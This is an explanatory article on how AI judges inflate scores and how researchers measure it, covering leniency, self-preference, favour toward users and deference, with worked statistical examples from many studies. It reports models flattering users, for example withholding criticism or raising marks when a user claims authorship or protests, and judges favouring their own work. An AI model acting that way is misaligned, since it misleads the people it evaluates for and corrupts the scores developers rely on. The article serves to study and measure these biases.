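# Do AI judges overrate their partners and themselves? Inflated scores, their causes and how to measure them

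## What it means for an AI judge to overrate someone

Suppose a user gives a language model an essay, says that she wrote it, and asks for a mark out of ten. The model gives it an 8. In a new conversation, the same model receives the same essay as the work of an unnamed student and gives it a 6. The essay is the same, so the two extra points come from the author being the person asking, from the way she asked, or from chance, and someone who sees only the 8 cannot tell which.

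An AI judge is a language model asked to score, grade or give a verdict on a piece of work or behaviour. AI judges are now widely used to grade coursework, review code, rate conversations and assess other AI agents, and developers use the scores to compare models and train new ones. A judge overrates someone when its score is higher than a baseline, which is another score for the same work. The baseline may be a known correct answer, the marks of human raters, or the score the same judge gives when the cue under test (here, "I wrote this") is missing. Inflation is the amount by which a score exceeds the stated baseline. In the example, it is 2 points, measured against the judge's own mark for a stranger.

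### What the judge receives and what it returns

A general-purpose model becomes a judge through its prompt. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, writes the procedure in one line:

$$J \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(p \oplus r \oplus q)$$

Here p is the task, r the response or responses to be judged, q the instruction to act as a judge, and J the verdict. The sign ⊕ joins the pieces into a single prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts of a scoring prompt: a description of the job, the item to be scored, a rubric that defines each score, and sometimes a reference answer with its score. In the paper's template, the judge writes feedback first and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

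Prompt details unrelated to the item being judged can change its score. When Li and colleagues reversed the rubric so that the description of a 5 came first, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its score on 20 to 24 percent of responses across four benchmarks. They had turned random sampling off, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Adding "I wrote this" when submitting the essay also changes the prompt. To attribute a change in score to the author's identity, a researcher has to show that such a remark pushes scores in a consistent direction, which an irrelevant change of layout need not do.

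An AI judge's verdict can take several forms. The most familiar is an absolute score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two responses and names the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of AI judges, describes both formats and reports that pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the responses. When the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time.

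A judge may also return a bare pass or fail, as in code review. Its true positive rate is the share of correct work it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect work it rejects. A judge that passes everything has a perfect true positive rate and a true negative rate of zero. Finally, a judge may give written feedback with no number, which is what most people get when they ask a chatbot what it thinks of their work.

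### Four causes of a high score

A high rating may simply reflect good work. This is easy to forget when a strong model rates its own answers or when conditions have made the work easier. Developers often test customer-service agents on language models that play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared these simulated customers with real ones. The agents succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators, which volunteered information up front and kept cooperating when the agent made mistakes. If a simulated customer gave the agent a high rating, part of that rating could accurately reflect a conversation that went well.

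A second possibility is leniency, a judge's tendency to score all work high, whoever made it. The opposite is severity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked legal exam papers written by language models and gave uniformly higher marks than the human examining committee. Its discrimination was also poor. Discrimination is how well a judge's scores separate good work from bad, whatever their average level, and GPT-4o's marks barely separated the much better papers from the much worse.

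An AI judge's leniency can vary separately from its ability to tell better work from worse. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. All twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks (between 0.47 and 0.56), but the average scores of the most lenient and most severe models differed by 219 points. Eleven of the twelve were stricter than the human reference, so not all AI judges are generous towards everybody.

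A judge may also favour a particular party. The relationship effect is the part of a score that depends on who the rated party is to the judge, after accounting for work quality and leniency. The rated party may be a user who submits her own essay or describes her own conduct, a conversation partner or teammate, such as another AI agent with which the judge has just finished a job, or the judge itself, when a model grades its own answers. A partner, broadly, is any person or AI system that the judge is talking to or has worked with and whose performance it rates, so a user can also be a partner. Self-preference is the tendency to score one's own outputs above equally good outputs from others.

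The fourth cause is scoring deference, in which a score moves towards what the rated party or another rater says it should be, without new evidence. Suppose the judge first gives the essay a 6, the user replies that her teacher thought it was worth a 9, and the judge raises its mark to 8. She has added no evidence about the essay's quality that the judge could check. *Pander Score* (2026) measures a related effect, which is how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the stance implied in the user's prompt. Its results for the flagship models of mid-2026 range from essentially zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

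Much of the literature groups favour and deference together as sycophancy, which means shaping an answer to please the user at the expense of accuracy or of the model's own independent assessment. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, separates the two by when the tilt appears. One of its criteria covers favour, where the first judgment already leans the user's way before any pressure. In one case, a user had changed the locks over a suspected theft and wanted to hear that this was proportionate. Grok 4.6 agreed flatly in its first reply, with more certainty than the evidence allowed. A model that called the lockout hasty and then changed its verdict after two rounds of protest would be showing deference instead, which probably needs a different remedy.

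In practice, the two causes also reinforce each other. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models deferred to a mistaken opinion significantly more often when the prompt stated it in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("They believe"). Models seem to give a claim more weight when it comes from the person they are talking to.

### The score as a sum

A simple equation keeps most of these causes apart:

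score = quality + leniency + relationship effect + noise

or, for judge i and rated party j,

$$s_{ij} = q_j + \ell_i + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Quality depends only on the work, leniency only on the judge (it is negative for a severe judge), and the relationship effect on the particular combination of judge and person or model being judged. Noise is the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same work more than once.

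The idea of splitting a rating into parts comes from psychology, where researchers ask every member of a group to rate every other member. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2020) explains it with ratings of liking. How much Anna says she likes Ben depends on the average rating in the group, how much Anna likes people in general, how much people in general like Ben, and what is left over, which is Anna's particular liking for Ben. If Anna is an AI judge, how much she likes people in general corresponds to her leniency. How much people in general like Ben corresponds to his quality, but only imperfectly, because if every judge in the group overrates confident prose, this method will count a confident writer's inflated scores as quality.

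The amount of inflation measured depends on the baseline. Suppose the essay deserves a 7, and the judge marks all work 1 point too low but adds 2 points for a user's own work. The user gets 7 − 1 + 2 = 8 and the stranger gets 7 − 1 = 6. The inflation is 2 points when measured against the judge's own mark for the stranger, but only 1 point when measured against a panel of accurate human markers, who give the essay a 7, because the judge's severity hides half of the favour. A judge that marked 2 points too low would give the user a 7 and look fair by the human standard, even though it would give the stranger a 5.

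The first comparison subtracts one of the judge's marks from the other. Quality and leniency appear in both marks and cancel, which leaves the relationship effect plus some noise. The stranger's mark usually comes from blind evaluation, in which the judge has no information about who produced the work. Leniency also cancels in a pairwise choice if the effects add together as assumed, because it raises both candidates equally. Favour towards one candidate can still decide the winner.

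One statistical limit of the equation is that a single rating on a single variable is not enough to separate a relationship effect from measurement error, as Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) point out in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*. To separate the two, the judge has to score the work more than once, or on more than one measure. Sunkavalli had each model score each essay three times, which made it possible to split up the variation in the marks. Differences between essays, including the topics set, accounted for about 60 percent of the variation, and differences in severity between judges for 16.7 percent. Another 14.3 percent came from how individual judges scored particular essays, beyond those overall differences, and 7.8 percent was noise between repeated scorings.

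That last figure shows how the word "relationship" can mislead. The students who wrote those essays were neither users nor teammates of the judges. The judges' reactions would still count as relationship effects in the social relations model, although they are closer to differences in taste, as when one judge likes an essay that another finds dull. To isolate favour that depends on who the author is to the judge, a researcher has to either hold the work fixed and vary that relationship, or average over enough pieces of work for differences in taste to cancel out.

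Leniency also varies more than a single term suggests. Sunkavalli found the judges relatively harder on strong essays than on weak ones in two of four sets of English essays, and the reverse in another set. The sum also has no term for deference, which is the difference between a judge's scores before and after someone claims the work is good. If a user says both that she wrote the essay and that it deserves a 9, any rise in the score will look like a relationship effect unless the experiment also tests each statement alone.

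Researchers fit several refinements of this sum to real scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for instance, subtracts the rater's severity from the summary's quality and uses the difference to predict the odds of the next higher rating.

### When the praise and the mark disagree

Overrating is hard to calculate from written feedback, because the warmth of a comment is a poor guide to the score beside it. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared three commercial models with human instructors on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. The models' marks followed the instructors' fairly closely, with correlations of about 0.8. On a ten-point scale, Qwen was lenient by 1.28 points on average, DeepSeek was strict by 0.55, and Gemini was close to neutral.

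The models' comments differed far less than their marks. DeepSeek, the strict marker, included praise in 83.5 percent of its comments, compared with 63.7 percent for the teachers. For answers that the teachers had marked between 0 and 2, about half of the models' comments included praise, compared with 22.6 percent of the teachers'. Zhao and colleagues also used a program to rate the emotional tone of the comments' words from −1 to +1. For these weakest answers, the teachers' comments averaged −0.07, while the models' averaged between +0.17 and +0.26.

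The purpose of the comments may be part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues describe them as coverage checklists, which note what the answer mentions, what it leaves out and what to improve. A list like that can sound encouraging even about an answer worth 1 out of 10, because it doesn't have to place the answer on a scale as a mark does. So a student can receive an accurate mark and still get a misleading impression from the comments, and a researcher who counts kind words will find inflation even when the scores aren't inflated.

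The opposite mistake is to excuse a missing verdict as tact. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, give the example of a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model asked to evaluate "the narrator" called the conduct highly unethical and potentially illegal. When a user sent the same post as their own message, the model replied that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection. Gentler wording alone would be a matter of politeness, so Li and colleagues ignore tone and record only whether the reply still implies that the person acted wrongly.

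### The findings of 2023 and their retests

The two main suspicions about AI judges, that they favor their own text and that they favor text their users wrote or like, both date from 2023. Zheng and colleagues observed that, compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10 percent higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25 percent higher one, although they said their data were too limited to establish a bias. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) argued that higher scores caused by self-bias do not necessarily reflect better text. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that assistants were more positive about a passage when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

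Researchers have since retested both findings with better controls, and the finding about users has held up better than the one about self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) attributed an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on questions they could not answer well themselves. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no general self-preference under blind evaluation once they controlled for quality and severity, but scores rose when the work was labelled as the judge's own. To test bias towards users, Li and colleagues gave seven models posts about personal conflicts. When the user was the post's author, the models withheld between 27.7 and 46.3 percent of the critical judgments they had made about the same conduct in a third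 party.

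## Choosing a baseline and measuring inflation against it

In an invented example, a hundred students each write an essay, and human markers give the essays an average of 6.0 out of 10. An AI judge that is told nothing about the students gives the same essays an average of 6.8. When the prompt adds "the user wrote this", the judge's average rises to 7.5.

The inflation is 1.5 points when measured against the human markers. The blind score separates this into two parts: 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8 points of leniency that the judge would show any author, and a relationship effect of 7.5 − 6.8 = 0.7 points that only the user gets.

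The 0.7 is an average of a hundred differences, one per essay, and some essays will gain more than others. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95 percent interval for the average is then

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.7 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.4 \text{ to } 1.0$$

where d̄ is the average difference, s_d its standard deviation and n the number of essays. Zero lies well outside the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

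The interval is this narrow because the judge marked the same essays twice. If the researcher had added the remark to one hundred essays and left it off a different hundred, differences between the essays would have widened the interval. If marks had a standard deviation of 2 across essays, it would run from about 0.15 to 1.25.

The two parts of the total are also not equally reliable. The 0.8 is only as accurate as the human markers' scores. The 0.7 doesn't depend on those scores, but it is accurate only if the remark about the user was the only thing that changed.

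### Known answers and human marks

For mathematics, code with tests and multiple-choice questions, a researcher can compare the judge's verdict with a known correct answer. Suppose a judge repeatedly chooses between its own answer and a rival's. Roytburg and colleagues define its bias as the average probability that it votes for itself, minus the share of cases in which its answer really was the better one. They then split the bias into two parts:

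$$\text{bias} = (1-A)\,w - A\,(1-m)$$

A is the share of cases in which the judge's own answer is better, w is the probability that it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and m is the probability that it votes for itself when its answer is better. The first product is the share of all cases in which the judge wrongly votes for itself, and the second is the share in which it fails to vote for itself when it should. These two errors can cancel out. For example, if a judge's answer is better in half the cases, and it votes for itself in 70 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, its bias is zero even though it wrongly votes for itself in 15 percent of all cases.

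A known answer shows that a vote was wrong, but not why. A judge that failed a question may be unable to recognise the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and asked for the vote again. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5 percent, which was 7.6 points lower than its average for other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3 percent, 6.5 points higher than its average for other models'. Question difficulty therefore explained all of the apparent favouritism in Llama 3.1 8B and most of it in Llama 4 Scout.

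Essays, conduct and teamwork have no answer key, so researchers usually use human ratings as the baseline. But a gap between a judge and human raters may be ordinary disagreement. Li and colleagues asked models to assess the narrators of posts about personal conflicts, presenting each narrator as a third party. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 94 percent of the narrators to be in the wrong, and Qwen 2.5 only 58 percent. If human readers put the figure at, say, 75 percent, Claude would look harsh and Qwen sycophantic, even though neither was responding to the narrator as a user. Li and colleagues reject human judgments as a baseline for sycophancy because the gap may reflect a more general mismatch between models and people.

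Human raters also disagree with one another. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators score each of 5,364 model answers. All three gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only 0.28. Alpha is unreliable when nearly all the scores are high, as they were here, so the annotators probably agreed less than the 81 percent suggests but more than the alpha does.

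A judge's tastes can also cause errors when humans don't share them. Suppose a judge likes long answers and the human raters do not. If the judge also writes long answers, its taste for length will look like self-preference. If it writes short ones, the same taste can hide a real self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and their estimates barely changed, but tastes that researchers haven't thought to control for could still cause errors.

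Human marks are still needed, but only to set the zero point of the severity scale. Sunkavalli recalculated the severity of his twelve essay judges using their own average as the reference instead of the human marks. The order of the judges and the 219-point gap between the strictest and the most lenient stayed the same. Only statements such as "this judge is stricter than people" depended on the human marks.

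### Other judges as the baseline

A panel of other models is cheaper than human raters. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer 420 questions and then mark all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. The baseline for each model was the average mark from the other eleven. To check this baseline, they repeated the marking on 264 questions with known answers. Across the twelve models, peer marks correlated with accuracy at 0.90, while self-marks correlated at only 0.54.

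So the panel's marks carry real information, but a model that marks itself above the panel may just be a lenient marker. Another obvious baseline, the marks the same model gives to others, has a different flaw. Written out with the terms of the score equation, and assuming that the peers play no favourites, the two comparisons are:

own mark − peers' marks for the same work = difference in leniency + self-preference

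own mark − marks given to others' work = difference in quality + self-preference

Psychologists argued for decades over the same choice. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) describe two traditions in research on people who think too well of themselves. One defines them as people who see themselves more positively than they see others, and the other as people who see themselves more positively than others see them. In their account, the debate was protracted because researchers failed to notice the difference. They proposed dividing a person's self-rating into how she rates people generally, how people generally rate her, and what is left.

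A panel's size can also mislead. If its members make the same mistakes, adding more of them adds little. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would have been expected if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

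A panel used to measure favouritism should score without knowing who wrote the work. If every member sees "the user wrote this" and adds a point, a judge that does the same will look unbiased compared with the panel.

### The same judge without the cue

A judge's own blind score avoids most of these problems. Subtracting it removes the effects of the judge's leniency, unusual preferences and difficulty with hard questions, at least on average.

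The blind score also shows whether the cue raised or lowered scores. Chae and colleagues compared work labelled as the judge's own with work labelled as another model's. A gap between the two could come from higher scores for the first or lower scores for the second. The blind score showed that GPT-5.5's gap came almost entirely from marking down work labelled as another model's, so it should not be called inflation.

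A blind score cannot show whether a judge is accurate, since a judge can treat all authors equally and still score their work wrongly. Removing the author's name also leaves the author's style, which may still influence the judge. If a judge favours its own style, that bias is already in the blind score, so subtracting the blind score removes it from the measured inflation. Chae and colleagues tried to rule this out by having models choose story elements from a fixed list, so that no judge saw another model's prose. A simple classifier could still identify which of ten models had made a selection in 51 percent of cases, about five times the rate expected by chance. It is unknown whether the judges also picked up on that pattern.

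Another weakness is that the blind prompt mentions no author. "The user wrote this" adds both that a person wrote the essay and that this person is the user. The first may affect the score by itself. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that three current models generally scored a document higher with a person's name in the filename than with no author in it. In the essay example, suppose a third prompt, "a student wrote this", produces an average of 7.0. Then 0.2 of the 0.7 points come from mentioning a human author and 0.5 from the author being the user.

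Attribution to a third party is therefore the closer comparison for questions about users. Li and colleagues used it for their Reddit posts, but they asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions only in the third-party version. The user's version was just the post. The models may have withheld some criticism from users because nobody had asked for a verdict. A cleaner test would ask the model the same question in both versions.

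### Changing only the stated author

In an attribution swap, the researcher keeps the text identical and changes only the stated author. Popov took four of his own documents that had never been online and gave each one six filenames: one neutral, two with human names, and three that named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then rated the writing quality from 0 to 10. Any consistent difference in scores between versions of the same document must come from the filename, because nothing else differs.

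The swap tells a researcher what a label does, but in ordinary use labels are mostly true, and a judge may also respond to the real author's style. A two-by-two design separates the two by crossing the true author with the stated one. To extend the invented example, suppose the judge also marks a hundred essays by other people and that each essay appears once with each label. The average marks might be:

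| | Label: "the user wrote this" | Label: "a student wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Essay really by the user | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Essay really by someone else | 7.1 | 6.6 |

In each row, changing the label changes the score by 0.5 points. In each column, changing the true author changes it by 0.4 points, either because the users wrote better essays or because the judge gives their style higher scores. A researcher who used only truthful labels would compare 7.5 with 6.6 and report favouritism of 0.9 points, almost twice the effect of the label.

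The table also shows whether the two effects interact, meaning that the size of one depends on the other. If the label raised the marks of the user's real essays by 0.8 and those of other people's by 0.2, the judge might be giving the label more weight when the writing seemed to confirm it.

Chae and colleagues used this design for models judging their own work. They kept the labels anonymous ("your own selection" or "another language model") because the reputation of a real name, such as Claude or Gemini, could affect the score and look like bias towards a related model. To match the work for quality, they paired each judge's own selection with one from another model that the judge had given a similar score when blind, within 0.25 points overall and 1 point on each of four criteria, on a seven-point scale. This gave 40 pairs per judge.

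Matching work on quality as the judge sees it makes the effect of a label easier to detect. But if a judge already overrates its own style when blind, its work will be matched with better work by others, and the comparison won't show the bias. A researcher who wants to measure blind self-preference therefore needs a different design. Matching on noisy scores also risks pairing work whose scores were close only by chance and will differ when it is scored again. Chae and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring every selection three times.

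### Better work that looks like favour

A judge may give its own work, or its partner's, a higher average mark because that work is good. Treating the higher mark as proof of bias is the most common mistake in this field. Among the ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested blind, Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, rating its own selections 1.09 points above everyone else's. But nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

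Spiliopoulou and colleagues show how differences in answer quality can exaggerate or conceal a judge's bias toward its own answers. They imagine a judge that scores each answer at 0.8 times its true quality, plus a bias of 0.25 if the answer is its own. If all the answers have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives other models 0.40 and itself 0.65, so the gap equals the bias. If the other models' answers stay at 0.5 but the judge's own have a quality of 0.7, it gives itself 0.81 and the gap grows to 0.41. If its own have a quality of only 0.3, it gives itself 0.49 and the gap shrinks to 0.09, although the bias is still 0.25.

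Their remedy is to include a human score for every answer in the calculation. In simplified form, the model is

$$s = \delta_j + \beta_j\,h + \gamma_j \cdot \text{is\_self}$$

where h is the human score, δ_j the judge's leniency, β_j how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones, and γ_j the extra it gives itself. The full version has another term for answers from the judge's own model family. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with averages from models of other families, they reached similar conclusions, which suggests that a panel can stand in for people when people are too expensive.

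With users, the confound is easier to avoid, because a researcher can give the judge the same essay under two labels. The full confound returns when she studies real conversations or teams. People who mention that they wrote an essay may have worked harder on it. Agents that finish a job together may work better together than those that don't, so the high ratings they give each other may be deserved.

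### One model for judge, producer and relationship

When many judges score work from many producers, a mixed-effects model can estimate all the parts at once. Chae and colleagues used this one for their blind scores:

score = b₀ + b_S · is_self + judge + producer + item + noise

Here b₀ is the overall average. The variable is_self equals 1 when the judge made the work and 0 otherwise, so b_S is the number of points a judge adds for its own work. The judge and producer terms correspond to leniency and quality in the score equation, and the model estimates both from everyone's marks. The item term covers what is specific to a single piece of work and keeps the model from treating repeated marks for one piece as marks for several. The model is called "mixed" because it combines b_S, a single fixed number, with the judge, producer and item terms, which it treats as random draws from populations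 of judges, producers and items.

The judge term is useful only when there is more than one judge. *GIM* (2026) points out that if a researcher changes judges between two leaderboard tests, she cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a stronger model or a more lenient judge.

The model assumes that all judges respond equally to quality, which caused a problem for Chae and colleagues. Two of their ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. If a judge gives every piece of work a 6 when the general average is 5, and its own work is a point worse than average, the model predicts that it will give itself 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. It gives itself a 6 like everyone else, and the extra point is counted as self-preference. b_S was 0.18 points with all ten judges included and practically zero without those two. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' β_j is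 one way to deal with this, because it allows some judges' scores to follow quality less closely than others'.

To extend the model from the self to a partner, a researcher adds one more variable:

score = b₀ + b_S · is_self + b_P · is_partner + judge + producer + item + noise

The variable is_partner equals 1 when the judge is talking to the producer or has worked with it. To estimate b_P, each judge has to rate both partners and strangers, and each producer has to be rated by both. If every agent has one teammate and rates only that teammate, no calculation can separate favour from a lenient judge or a good producer. The researcher should also assign partners at random, so that good agents don't end up together, and show the outside judges the full record of the collaboration. Otherwise a teammate may give a higher mark because it knows more about what its partner did.

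The social relations model, the psychological model behind the example of Anna and Ben, has the same structure. Kenny (2021) recalls developing it with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s. Warner, Kenny and Stoto proposed an early version in 1979, and Kenny and La Voie set out the model under its present name in a 1984 chapter, "The Social Relations Model", in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*. In the notation of Nestler and colleagues, person i's rating of person j is

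$$y_{ij} = \beta + p_i + t_j + r_{ij}$$

The first term is the average over all ratings, p is the effect of the rater, t is the effect of the target, and r is the effect of their relationship. The rater and target effects correspond to the judge and producer terms above. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, call the rater effect "leniency" when the rating is about liking.

The mixed-effects model estimates how much one named kind of relationship, such as being a partner, adds to a score on average, while the social relations model estimates how much relationships matter overall, measured by how widely r varies from pair to pair. Among people, r can vary a great deal. For one set of leadership ratings from small task groups, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) estimates a variance of 0.14 for raters, 0.66 for targets and 0.58 for particular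 pairs. Who was rating whom therefore mattered almost as much as who was being rated, although the figure for pairs may include some measurement error.

The standard social relations design also leaves out self-ratings. Everyone rates everyone else, and as Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, notes, the cells on the diagonal of the table are empty. It therefore fits teammates better than self-preference. Popov filled in the diagonal by prediction when he tested three models on texts they had written themselves. The logic is easiest to see with three judges, A, B and C. If leniency and quality simply add up, the mark A should give its own text is

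A's mark for B + C's mark for A − C's mark for B

because C's leniency and B's quality cancel out. If these marks are 7, 6 and 5, A should give itself an 8. If it gives itself 8.5, the extra half point is self-preference or noise.

When agents rate one another, the psychological model, unlike the simpler equation, can test whether an agent that gives a particular teammate especially high marks also gets especially high marks from that teammate. Kenny calls this dyadic reciprocity. A high correlation between the two sets of marks would be a warning sign for any system in which agents approve each other's work.

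### Scale limits and lost differences

A ceiling on the scale can hide favouritism. If the judge in the essay example had given the blind essays an average of 9.7, the remark about the user could have added at most 0.3 points, even if the judge was just as generously inclined. The averages in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data were mostly between 90 and 100 percent of the maximum, leaving little room for bias to raise them. Popov picked his four documents partly because they were "not very good", and their marks ranged from 2.5 to 6.8, which left more room for inflation to show.

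Another solution is to model the chance of each score instead of averaging the scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends the many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. As *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, the probability of a score k is

$$P(X=k) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k}(\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_m)\right)$$

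where θ is the ability of the model that did the work, δ the difficulty of the task, α the severity of the judge, and τ_m the difficulty of getting from score m − 1 to score m. The steps need not be equal, so going from 9 to 10 can be harder than going from 5 to 6. A researcher could add a relationship effect to the same sum. The simplest case, a pass or fail, shows why this helps. An advantage that raises the chance of a pass from 50 to 73 percent for a borderline piece of work raises it only from 95 to 98 percent for a strong one. The average scores suggest that the judge favours strong work less, while the Rasch model finds the same advantage in both cases.

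Average inflation also has to be reported separately from discrimination, because a judge can inflate scores and still separate weak work from strong, or fail to separate them without inflating the average. In the essay example, suppose the weaker half of the essays had a blind average of 5.8 and the stronger half 7.8. If one judge adds 0.7 points to every essay and another adds 1.4 to the weak essays and nothing to the strong ones, both judges raise the overall average from 6.8 to 7.5, but the second also shrinks the gap between weak and strong essays from 2.0 points to 0.6. Subtracting 0.7 from every score would correct the first judge's scores, but the second judge's would still average 0.7 points too high for the weak essays and 0.7 too low for the strong ones.

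A full report would give both the average shift and a measure of how well the scores follow a trusted standard, such as a correlation or Spiliopoulou and colleagues' β_j. For pass or fail verdicts, the true positive and true negative rates serve the same purpose.

### Repeated runs, other wordings and reversed cues

Because of noise, a small effect can only be seen over many runs. Popov's pilot study found that repeated marks varied with a standard deviation of about 0.54. To compare two labels, with a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points, he needed

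$$N = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.536^2 \times 10.5}{0.1^2} \approx 600$$

marks for each label, or about 150 for each of his four documents. He collected 152.

Repetition removes only chance variation. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased number". Researchers also learn little about other texts by repeatedly scoring the same one. On average across Popov's documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave those with its own name 0.10 points less than those with a rival's name. The difference was −0.56 for a book excerpt and +0.75 for a short answer to an economics exam question. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by models, he estimated that only about 18 percent of the variation that labels caused in Sonnet's scores was consistent across texts, compared with about 63 percent for the other two judges. An average near zero can therefore hide large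 effects on individual authors, such as a student submitting a single essay. A study needs many texts as well as many runs, and its margin of error should depend on the number of texts. For his tests of average bias in the second experiment, Popov counted 30 independent writing tasks, although he had 25,920 marks.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Sunkavalli paraphrased his scoring instructions and compared the order of the judges from most to least severe. The order hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). How the text reaches the judge can matter too. In an exploratory check, Popov sent the exam answer to Sonnet by three routes. Adding Claude's name raised the mark by 0.69 points when he used an outside service, changed it by 0.01 when another Claude model passed on the text, and lowered it by 0.28 when that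 model passed on a file. A result from a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the judge. Li and colleagues guarded against this by asking for each third-party assessment in five wordings and taking the majority verdict.

Reversing a cue tests whether a judge responds to the meaning of a remark or only to its presence. If "I wrote this" raises a score, then "I didn't write this" should not raise it as much, and a sycophantic judge should raise the score for "I wrote this" and lower it for "my rival wrote this". *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reports a test of this kind on literary style, in which thirteen models chose between passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them. The models chose GPT-4's version 49 percent of the time without labels, 30 percent with correct labels and 64 percent with the labels switched.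 The passages were the same throughout, so the 34-point difference between the two labeled conditions has to come from the labels. The pattern held under two changes of wording, one of which described the machine as "an award-winning AI".

If the models' verdicts had changed at random between the two versions of a post, the models would sometimes have cleared a narrator at first and then found fault once the narrator became the user. Li and colleagues looked for such reversals and found almost none. Llama 3.3 withheld the largest share of its critical verdicts from users, but it found fault with only one of the 25 narrators it had first cleared. Twenty-five is a small sample, and Claude had cleared only 12 narrators, so the comparison is weakest for the models that were harshest to begin with. It would be stronger with posts in which the narrator had plainly done nothing wrong.

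## Leniency towards all work, whoever made it

A judge that marks everyone generously will give high scores to its users, its teammates and itself without favouring any of them. Researchers who have compared AI judges with human experts have found some that are generous, some that are harsh and some with almost no average error. The same judge often overrates weak work and underrates strong work.

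### Judges that accept almost everything

The clearest case of leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models each wrote line-by-line feedback to help the students fix their mistakes. Each model then judged all the models' feedback, including its own, and labelled each item valid or invalid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models, and counted an item as invalid if its suggestion was wrong or if it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

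Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all fourteen judges. Favour towards a particular author can't explain this, because the prompt described every author as a "Teaching Assistant". That title may have made the judges more trusting in general, although the prompt also warned them that the feedback might be invalid.

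Jain and colleagues give a formula for what such a judge does to a producer's apparent quality:

$$a = g \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-g)(1-\mathrm{TNR})$$

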